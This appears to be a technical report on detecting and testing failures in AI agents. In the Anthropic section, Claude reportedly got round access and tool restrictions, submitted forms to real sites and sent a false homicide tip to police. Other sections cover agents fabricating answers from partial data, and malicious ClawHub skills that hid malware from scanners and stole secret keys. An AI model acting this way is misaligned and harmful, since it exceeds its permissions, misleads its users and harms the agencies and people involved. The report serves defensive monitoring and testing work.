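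Before relying on any of these scores, a company would have to test the detector on its own traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift against AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. All of them did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, including one that had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. Neither they nor Zavrak trained Zavrak's detector on one benchmark and tested it on another.

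A company could retrain the detector on its own data, but it would need examples of attacks. In a separate experiment with GAT, Zavrak reached an AUROC of 0.800 on RAS-Eval with a tenth of the labels, compared with 0.944 with all of them. A tenth is roughly 350 sessions, and about 300 of those are attacks, far more attacks than most companies will have on file. Zavrak also tried training the network first on unlabelled benign sessions, which any company has plenty of, but found no reliable benefit.

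AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, did carry over without retraining. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the newest step serves some other goal. It doesn't look at what the tools return. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with the open model Llama 3.3, but at an attack rate of 2%, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be correct on AgentDojo but only 5% on AgentDrift, so changing the model doesn't reliably solve the problem of false alarms.

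### Learning normal behaviour, and stopping a run midway

Two other designs avoid some of these difficulties. TraceAegis needs no examples of attacks, and TrajAD can act before a run is over.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) starts from records of an agent's normal runs. The main example is a clinic assistant that looks up a list of symptoms, asks which departments fit the patient's complaint and fetches a checklist from each one. The program uses the order of the calls to work out which tools come first, which follow and which can change places. It then splits the runs into short standard sequences, and a language model writes a rule for each, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

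TraceAegis checks a new run in two steps. It first looks for sequences of tools that did not appear in earlier runs. If it finds none, a language model compares the details of the run with the rules. If an agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass the first check and fail the second.

The test data covered the clinic assistant and a purchasing assistant, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. With DeepSeek-V3 as its model, TraceAegis had 96.7% precision and 96.3% recall for the clinic, and 93.0% precision and 93.3% recall for purchasing. The same model without the rules caught only about three quarters of the abnormal runs. TraceAegis's scores come from a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs and imply false positive rates of about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. Even the lower rate would produce over 3,000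 false alarms in 100,000 sessions.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, with security staff staging the attacks. It caught 132 of the 140 runs in which the staff had disturbed the sequence of tool calls, but the results don't include a false positive rate for the agent's ordinary work. All three agents follow a fairly fixed procedure. A general assistant whose tasks change every day would keep producing sequences that TraceAegis had never seen, most of them harmless.

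In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with four billion parameters to read an agent's run and identify the first step that went wrong. The model checks the run at regular intervals. If it finds a fault, it halts the agent, which goes back to the step before the error and tries again.

TrajAD's training data came from correct runs. An error was inserted into each, and a language model continued from there. This gave 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. The errors included using the wrong tool, looping pointlessly and continuing after the task was finished. TrajAD reached 82.9% precision and 82.5% recall. It identified the exact faulty step in 53.75% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models of similar size without this training.

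These are mistakes rather than attacks, so the scores are weak evidence of how TrajAD would handle a poisoned tool. The experiments also used recorded runs and did not measure how often going back a step rescued a live task. Some steps cannot be undone, such as sending an email or completing a payment. If checks run only every few steps, an agent could complete one of these before the next check.

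| | Zavrak's XGBoost | TraceAegis | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Labelled benign and attacked sessions | An agent's normal runs | Correct runs and copies with inserted errors |
| Reads | Arguments and responses | Tool order, arguments and responses | Tool calls, responses and the agent's reasoning |
| Acts | After the session | After the run | At intervals during the run |
| Needs in operation | A small embedding model | A language model to check the rules | A trained model beside the agent |

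All three read content, so none can run on a default telemetry record. TrajAD's requirement for the agent's reasoning may be the hardest to meet, because a company that uses an outside provider's model may not receive the full reasoning.

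## Anthropic's 2026 review of unintended actions by Claude on real websites

Anthropic keeps transcripts of its Claude models' test runs, so it has the content that such detectors need. Yet it took more than two months to find out that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip is among the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The evaluations in the title test the model, not its tools.

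### What Claude did on live sites

Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

Claude was searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms or collecting data, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. None of these tasks was related to hacking. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

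*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after the practice environments for the task failed to load. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) probably describes the same incident. It doesn't name the agency, but it reports that a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. The review includes more cases than categories, and the number of cases may grow, since Anthropic refers to those it has identified "to date".

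Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than four earlier incidents, in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But the report withholds the organisations' names and limits the detail about each case, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot check most of that judgement. They can check more of the Philadelphia case, because the police have spoken about it publicly.

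### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases. Claude filled in and submitted the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
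|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| Between 18 September and 7 October | Anthropic discovers it | 62 to 81 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The second row is an estimate. It relies on a TechCrunch report, relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If that is right, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering the tip, and most of the delay came before the discovery. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms the date Anthropic notified the police.

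The police had not known either. After the notice, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. No detective seems to have spent time on it. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and called on technology companies to take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

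Anthropic's safeguards did not limit the harm in this case. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives could have spent weeks on it before the company found the mistake.

### The calls left a record

Anthropic was able to tell the police which submission came from its model and to identify the model version and the task, so the run must have left a usable record. The police had a separate record of the same event, which confirms that the form arrived.

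While investigating the earlier break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The transcripts came from security tests, many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work).

OpenTelemetry's default record would probably have shown only a successful browser tool call, but anyone who read the form's text in the transcript could have seen the problem immediately.

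### Few of the records had a reader

Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The post predates the October report and does not cover the Philadelphia case, but this practice probably explains the delay.

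Reviewing a sample of transcripts is useful for finding habits but can easily miss a single event. If a company reviews 1% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes the one with the false tip is 1%. If 20 visa applications came from 20 separate runs, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Even then, the reviewing program has to flag the submission as a mistake.

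Anthropic found the new cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) for a Ukrainian news site. The review started in the same month as the tip, but the company did not find the tip until mid-September at the earliest.

The investigation of the break-ins helps to explain why such a search can take so long. To save time, Anthropic first had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These contained a fourth incident, a break-in in January that had gone undetected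 for about seven months even though its transcript was on file.

Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a human team around 153,000 hours at one minute each. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This does not rule out milder cases like the one from Philadelphia, since a false tip to the police is far less serious than a break-in.

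Anthropic runs automated monitors over the practice environments in which it trains its models. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Axelsson's concern about operators who lose faith in their alarms may apply here too, although Anthropic does not give a reason for the dismissals.

Reading the transcripts sooner would have shortened the delay, but only stopping the browser before it sent the form could have prevented the tip. If a program had checked every transcript within an hour, Anthropic could have asked the police to delete the tip that same day.

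### Rules that might have stopped the tip

A check on identity and permission alone would have allowed the call. Claude was supposed to be using the browser, and its assignment was to carry out tasks on web pages. A useful rule would have had to consider the website, the type of action or the text of the form. None of the obvious candidates is free of problems:

| Rule | Effect on the Philadelphia tip | Drawback |
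|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed websites | Stops it, unless the site is on the list | Defeats the purpose of a test on random pages |
| Block forms on addresses ending in .gov | Does not stop it, because the police site ends in .com | Misses many official sites |
| Hold every form until a person approves it | Stops it, if the person reads the form | Also holds search boxes and harmless sign-ups |
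| Tell the model not to submit forms | May stop it | Nothing enforces the instruction |

Holding every form for approval would have been the most reliable of these options, but it would have slowed the evaluation considerably, since websites use forms for searches as well as for tips to the police. A company could reduce the number of approvals by having a classifier read each form first, but the classifier would make mistakes.

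Anthropic believes that some of the failures could probably have been avoided if the tasks had specified the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of network access, according to the Korean summary. In August, the company had already advised outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its models to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Claude had received a false description of this kind in the earlier break-ins, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it reached were real.

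Under the same guidance, testers should confirm that a task can be completed, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline. Something very similar happened with the visa forms, where the practice environments did not load. A simple check that stops the task when the practice site is unavailable could have ended those runs before Claude went anywhere else. This check is easier to write than one that recognises a false murder tip, because it does not depend on what any form contains.

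Limits inside a single tool are weaker than they look. In two of the four categories in the October report, Claude got around an existing restriction. A rule at a gateway or in the network covers every route through it, so an agent has fewer ways to avoid the rule, provided all traffic passes through that gateway or network.

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier came too late for the Philadelphia case and probably would not have helped, because Claude had not escaped from anything and a task on randomly selected web pages involves internet access by design.

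### Switching off the live internet

Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents. According to the Korean summary, access will stay off until the security and monitoring measures are confirmed to work.

This rule is blunt, but it does not require anyone to predict which form an agent might fill in next. A model with no connection to a police website cannot send it a tip. The main risk is that the connection is open when everyone believes it is closed. This happened in the four break-ins, where an outside partner's test environment had a configuration error. In its guidance for partners, Anthropic therefore asks them to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

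This makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that will later work on real websites has to practise on copies. The copies lack much of the variety of the live web and need constant upkeep, and the visa case shows that they can fail too. The loss of realism is awkward because, according to Сизов, Anthropic considers its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. Tests on live websites would measure these skills most realistically.

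The suspension also covers only internal evaluations. Customers' agents still encounter real forms, often while following vague instructions. Anthropic accepts that unclear tasks come up every day and that better wording will not remove them, so it relies on several layers of protection, including training and classifiers. It is changing its training to make this kind of behaviour less likely. In August, it had already extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other work its staff do with agents based on its most advanced models.

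Pressure to disclose incidents faster has come from Washington. In a follow-up letter about the earlier break-ins, the office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives asked about Anthropic's internal rules for when to inform affected parties and the government. After the October report, a White House task force on AI demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, and called the requirement "not optional", according to Cross. In the Philadelphia case, immediate disclosure would have cut at most 19 of the 81 days, because a company cannot report an action it has not yet noticed.

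## MCP-Injector: testing what happens when tools fail

Anthropic's agents sent visa applications to a real government website after their practice sites failed to load. Testers might have discovered this behaviour earlier by making the practice sites fail on purpose. This method is called fault injection, in which engineers cause a fault in one part of a system and observe how the rest responds. They have long used it on hardware and operating systems, but most agent benchmarks are still designed as if every tool will respond correctly and on time.

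*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCP-Injector, a program that injects faults into MCP tool calls to imitate ordinary breakdowns rather than attacks.

### A proxy that breaks tools on purpose

MCP-Injector is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. It behaves like a server towards the agent and like a client towards the real server, so neither needs any changes. It handles each tool call in four steps:

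1. **Observe:** it reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. **Decide:** it chooses a fault, or none, based on its settings, any fault still in force and a random number. The random numbers come from a fixed starting value (a seed), so a tester can repeat the same sequence.
3. **Act:** it forwards the call and alters the response, delays the call, or answers with an error of its own.
4. **Record:** it logs what it did.

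There are six kinds of fault, which Iannillo and colleagues call operators. The last column gives each operator's share of the mix used in their experiment.

| Operator | Effect on the response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Changes one character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
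| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | Adds a wait of 30 seconds, half the time after which the connection gives up | 1.5% |
| Silent drop | Never returns | 8.2% |

A schedule determines how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every later call, and a transient one affects a single call. An intermittent fault lasts for a random number of calls and disrupts some of them. The best response depends on the schedule, because retrying helps with a transient fault but not with a permanent one.

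### How 57,240 threads became a mix of faults

To decide how often to inject each fault, Iannillo and colleagues studied reports about real MCP servers. In September 2025 they collected up to 200 recent threads from each of 1,774 public code repositories. Each thread was either an issue (a report of a problem) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Filtering left 57,240 threads. GPT-4o classified each by the type of failure and how long the failure lasted, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand as a check.

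Most of the threads (42,411) did not describe a failure. In 13,824 of the others, both the type and the duration of the failure were clear, and MCP-Injector bases its fault probabilities on these threads. For example, 9,075 threads described a permanent explicit error, so MCP-Injector picks that fault with a probability of 9,075 / 13,824, or 65.6%. Permanent faults of all types make up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%.

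These are shares of reported failures, which differ from failures in everyday use. Someone whose tool fails for ten seconds will usually try again, while a tool that fails every time is easy to reproduce and worth reporting. GitHub threads therefore over-represent permanent faults, and Iannillo and colleagues describe the mix as a stress test.

Permanent faults made up an even larger share of the experiment, accounting for all but nine of the 1,905 faults injected. We can therefore learn almost nothing about brief outages from the results. MCP-Injector picked a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool. In runs with a permanent explicit error, no tool worked, so switching tools did not help the agent.

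### What happened in 1,350 runs

The experiment used 25 tasks, each with one MCP server that offered several tools. Iannillo and colleagues combined them with:

- two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters
- three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the planning agent that comes with the benchmark MCP-Bench
- three conditions: no proxy, a proxy that changed nothing, and a proxy that injected faults
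- three seeds

This gives 25 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 runs. The task prompts, tool definitions and time limit were the same throughout. The idle proxy, which served as a control, had no significant effect on the scores. GPT-4o mini judged each finished run five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median was used as the run's score. Unfinished runs scored zero in the main analysis.

Faults cut the average task completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Completion rates were still between 88% and 97%, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the score fell by 57%, so nearly all of the loss came from worse answers. Scores fell most on tasks that needed live data. The drop was 97% for a task on game trends, but only 19% for unit conversion.

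The judge's scores are hard to interpret, though. One agent scored zero after reporting that it could not reach the map search tool and offering to try something else, which was probably the best available response. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and got 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A score of 3.23 therefore mixes bad answers with honest reports that the task was impossible.

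The larger model showed no clear advantage in coping with faults. It finished 91.1% of the runs in which faults were injected, against 95.6% for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was also present without faults. When it finished, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26). Iannillo and colleagues also compared the share of its fault-free score that each model kept under faults. They found almost no difference, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.39 in the smaller model's favour to 0.37 in the larger model's favour. Their subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore too strong, because the data cannot rule out a modest benefit from scale.

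The frameworks differed more, although the evidence is still weak. Faults lowered the MCP-Bench agent's score by 0.93 points more than LangChain's, and the OpenAI agent's by 0.84 more, but only the first difference was statistically significant, and only barely. After a failed call, the MCP-Bench agent tried a different tool 68% of the time, while the other two most often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. The MCP-Bench agent also made more calls and so encountered far more faults per run (8.6, against 2.3 for LangChain). This makes it hard to tell whether LangChain's score fell less because it handled faults better or because it encountered fewer of them.

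In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no agent worked out that a fault was permanent. They usually guessed that they had formatted the request wrongly and retried it with a small change, in one case twelve times in a row.

Both models come from one family and are much weaker than today's best, so these results may not carry over to other agents. The operators also leave out truncated responses, where a tool returns only part of the data, even though agents handle these particularly badly.

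### When a tool returns half the answer

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, which an agent can read (such as an error message), from quiet failures, which it has to infer (such as a list with half its rows missing).

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared the two in 2,100 runs with four agents built on different models. Their design avoids two of the problems above. Every task had another route to the answer, and the judge compared each answer with a known correct one and classified it as correct, fabricated or an honest report of failure.

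When the system denied the agent permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report and 15.3% in a fabricated answer. When the tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported the sum of $32,000 as total revenue, when the correct figure was $48,750.

To check that the content of the tool response caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues injected different responses at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and 16.0% after an explicit denial. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but did not help with partial data (38% before, 40% after), where an agent that has not detected the gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

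Results also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of all runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 33.0% of its answers right and the 8-billion-parameter version 18.9%, but these figures are not adjusted for performance without faults, so the larger version may simply be better at the tasks.

### Testing the tool itself

Fault injection tests the agent, but a tool can also give wrong answers when nobody has interfered with it. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) argue in *Open, Reliable, and Collective* that researchers have paid too little attention to this problem. They distinguish how accurately an agent uses a tool from how accurate the tool itself is.

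The OpenTools toolbox records each tool's version, known limits and test results. Users can submit a case that a tool got wrong. If a maintainer accepts the case, it becomes a regression test, which maintainers repeat later to check that the tool still works. Repeating the tests matters because a tool's output can change when the web service behind it changes, even if the tool's own code stays the same. Maintainers start the repeat tests by hand, so a tool could be wrong for some time before anyone notices.

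Agents scored between 5% and 22% higher with OpenTools than with an older toolbox, depending on the framework and model. Dang and colleagues attribute this to better tools, but OpenTools had 42 tools and the older toolbox had 13. Some of the gain must come from having tools for more tasks, and the experiment cannot show how much. Dang and colleagues leave the study of reliability over time to future work.

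A correct tool is of little use if its description misleads the model. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for at least one parameter and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns. When several servers offered the same function, the one whose description met the study's standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A well-described tool with poor code could presumably be chosen for the same reason, so testers should check the description against the tool's behaviour.

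*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) uses a program called *DCIChecker* to compare tool descriptions with source code. The paper does not treat mismatches as necessarily malicious, since developers often change the code and forget to update the documentation. *DCIChecker* needs the source code, which customers of a remote server rarely have, but they can still call the tool with known inputs and compare the results with the description.

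### Error messages an agent can act on

Many MCP servers pass on error messages that developers wrote for other developers. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 messages from 150 widely used servers. Of these, 949 included instructions on what the caller should do next, and about half of those instructions depended on information unavailable to the server, such as whether the caller could open a terminal.

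They then tested how much the wording of the error matters. They created 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure, in which a tool call failed partway through a task. Five OpenAI models continued each scenario from the same point, three times with each of six error texts, for a total of 15,120 runs. The models could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock. A run counted as a recovery if the task ended in the correct state.

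| Failure | What the message contained | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | Cause and a terminal command to run | 45% |
| Expired login | Cause only | 82% |
| Expired login | Cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
| Too many calls | Cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Too many calls | Cause only | 5% |
| Too many calls | Cause and the name of the call to repeat | 88% |

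Including the terminal command in the error message reduced recovery most for the most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. It recovered in 75% of runs when the message gave only the cause, but in 6% when the message also included the command. It usually handed the problem to the user, even though it had a login tool. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally. The message's wording made little difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, because the model could see what to correct.

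The 88% is probably too high for real services, because the repeated call in the experiment always succeeded at once, whereas a real service may keep refusing until enough time has passed. Developers should also word the message for a company policy refusal differently from the one for an expired login. An agent that looks for another way to get access after a refusal shows the persistence that Anthropic is trying to reduce.

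Software without a language model has even less information to work with when a tool fails. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) deliberately triggered 21 failures on ten servers. Structured fields in 18 responses showed that something had failed, but none gave the specific cause or indicated whether repeating the call was safe. The sample is small and contains no timeouts or half-completed operations, where repeating a call is most dangerous.

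### Changing one response at a time

When a developer changes an agent and a failure disappears, the change may have fixed it, or the tools may have returned something different that day. AgentCheck, a workbench for developers (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), removes this ambiguity by holding the tools' responses constant.

MCP-Injector first runs the agent with its real tools and saves every response. It then runs the same task again, answering matching calls with the saved responses but altering exactly one of them. If the agent reacts by making a call that was not in the first run, MCP-Injector sends that call to the real tool. The developer can see where the two runs diverge, add a fix and run the agent a third time with the same fault. The first run makes real calls, so a tool that sends payments needs a test account.

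AgentCheck has 120 ready-made scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. Of five agents, the best passed 105 and the weakest, based on Llama 3.3, passed 77. All five did worst on quiet faults such as outdated or contradictory data. When asked for India's current population, three presented a 2011 census figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

Each fix worked only for certain faults. When failed calls were retried, the Llama agent passed all ten timeout tests, up from three, but only three of the ten tests with outdated data, down from four. Retrying cannot help with outdated data because the first call appears to succeed. Mazumder and Lia warn that confirming a fix for one fault in one scenario does not certify the agent as a whole.

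An agent can fail a test without having ignored a warning. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline tool reported that it had changed a booking when it had not. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but they had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those. In the other 84, the agent had not yet looked at the booking or never did. The remedy for those runs is to make the agent check. In a matched set of 115 runs, removing a cue to read the booking again raised the number in which agents relied on the false report from 76 to 115.

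### A test plan for one tool

A company can combine these methods into a test plan for `check_bank_details`, the tool the accounts agent uses before it approves an invoice. The pass marks are examples, and a company would set its own based on what a mistake would cost. A security scanner would check separately for malicious code.

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 300 suppliers with known answers, including closed accounts, similar names and numbers that do not exist | All 300 correct |
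| Latency | 1,000 calls at the rate of the busiest hour | At least 950 within 2 seconds, none over 10 |
| Lasting failure | 60 agent runs for each of four faults: an error on every call, no reply, a truncated record and a year-old record | The agent never calls the invoice safe |
| Brief failure | 60 agent runs with one error, after which the tool works | Correct answer in at least 57, with no more than two retries |

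The test uses 300 cases because a tool that was wrong 1% of the time would get them all right with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1% for suppliers like these. Likewise, 60 runs without a false approval suggest a rate below about 5%, since 0.95⁶⁰ is also about 5%. That may still be too high for large payments, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 runs for each fault.

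The team should first run the agent 60 times without injecting faults, because a test can't measure fault tolerance if the agent fails even when the tool works. It should repeat the correctness test every week and after each update. Once the tool is in use, latency figures from its telemetry show whether it still meets the limit.

Suppose the tool gets all 300 suppliers right and answers 968 calls within 2 seconds, with the slowest taking 7. The agent handles errors and missing replies, but in 14 of the 60 runs with a truncated record it calls the invoice safe, because the missing part showed that the account was closed. The tool passes on correctness and latency, but the tool and agent together fail.

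The developer could fix this by making the tool return an error, instead of failing silently, whenever the record from the bank's database is incomplete. To test the fix, the team must truncate the record before it reaches the tool. MCP-Injector can't do this because it is a proxy between the tool and the agent, so it would cut the response only after the tool had checked the record.

This tool only reads data, so the agent can safely repeat a call. A payment tool needs one more test. The tester lets the payment go through, drops the reply and checks that the agent's retry does not pay the supplier twice.

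## ClawHub's scanning pipeline for agent skills

ClawHub is the public registry for skills written for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that went viral in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 26,229 of the skills listed there in June dated from March, or about 850 for each day of that month. That is too many for people to read, so ClawHub relies on automatic scanners and uses a language model to combine their reports into one verdict. A skill consists mostly of prose, so scanning it differs from scanning the code of an MCP server.

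### ClawHavoc

Early in 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) traces 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign of the same name. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities or, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own command-line program.

The skills looked professional, but each had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install something first. On Windows, this was a program that recorded keystrokes, packed in a password-protected ZIP file that antivirus scanners cannot look inside. Mac users had to copy a command from another website and paste it into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the malware was not in the skill itself, a scanner that checked only the skill's own files for known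 malware could easily have found nothing.

The other six skills worked differently. In two of them, a command hidden about 180 lines into working code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep their secret keys, to an outside address.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824. Other estimates were higher. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

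### One skill's way through the pipeline

OpenClaw responded in February by sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. ClawHub approved a skill automatically if the result was benign, added a warning if it was suspicious and blocked the download if it was malicious. It also rescanned all active skills daily, because a harmless skill can turn malicious in a later version. The Hacker News (2026) reported the maintainers' warning that the scanning was "not a silver bullet", since cleverly concealed instructions to the model might still get through.

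By the end of May, the pipeline had three scanners and a judge. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The researchers are from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Suppose a developer uploads a skill that collects invoices from a mailbox and enters the totals in a spreadsheet.

1. **VirusTotal** collects the results of about 70 antivirus engines and of services that rate web addresses. It is good at recognising known malware. If the developer wrote the script last week, it will probably find nothing, whether the script is harmless or not.
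2. **Static analysis** searches the skill's text and code for fixed patterns, such as commands that delete files or passwords written into the code. It might notice that the script reads the mailbox password, but it cannot tell whether the skill has a good reason to.
3. **SkillSpector**, NVIDIA's scanner, examines the instructions and the permissions that the skill declares, partly with a language model. It might report that the skill asks for the right to send email when it only needs to read it.
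4. **ClawScan**, ClawHub's own system, gives these reports to a language model, along with details of the skill's origin and moderation history. The model returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. In the study by Koc and colleagues, the model was GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills.

The judge mainly checks whether a skill's contents match its stated purpose. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) records the judge's verdict on a skill that was supposed to check other skills. According to its documentation, the skill ran a VirusTotal scan and needed a key to that service, but its code only searched for patterns locally and exempted itself from the search. The judge rated it suspicious with high confidence. A suspicious verdict means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, so legitimate skills can receive one too. A remote control for Roku televisions, published by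 a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its documentation barely mentioned.

The pipeline keeps changing, so the figures below describe it as it was in May and June 2026. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's own analysis, but no longer lists VirusTotal. A.I.G cannot read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem.

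### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners' results on 67,453 skills, using each skill's latest public version as of 31 May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or 52.8%. Only one scanner flagged the skill in 81.9% of those cases. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills and 1.31% of the flagged ones.

For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills both flagged by the number at least one flagged. The highest result was 10.4%, for static analysis and SkillSpector. The result was 9.4% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 6.5% for VirusTotal and static analysis.

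A simpler measure would be how often two scanners give the same result, but it is misleading when flags are rare. VirusTotal and static analysis agree on 87.4% of skills, mostly because each leaves more than nine tenths of them unflagged. Two scanners that flagged skills at random, at the same rates, would agree on 86.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

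For these two scanners, kappa is (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The other two pairs have kappas of 0.045 and 0.082, so all three values are close to zero.

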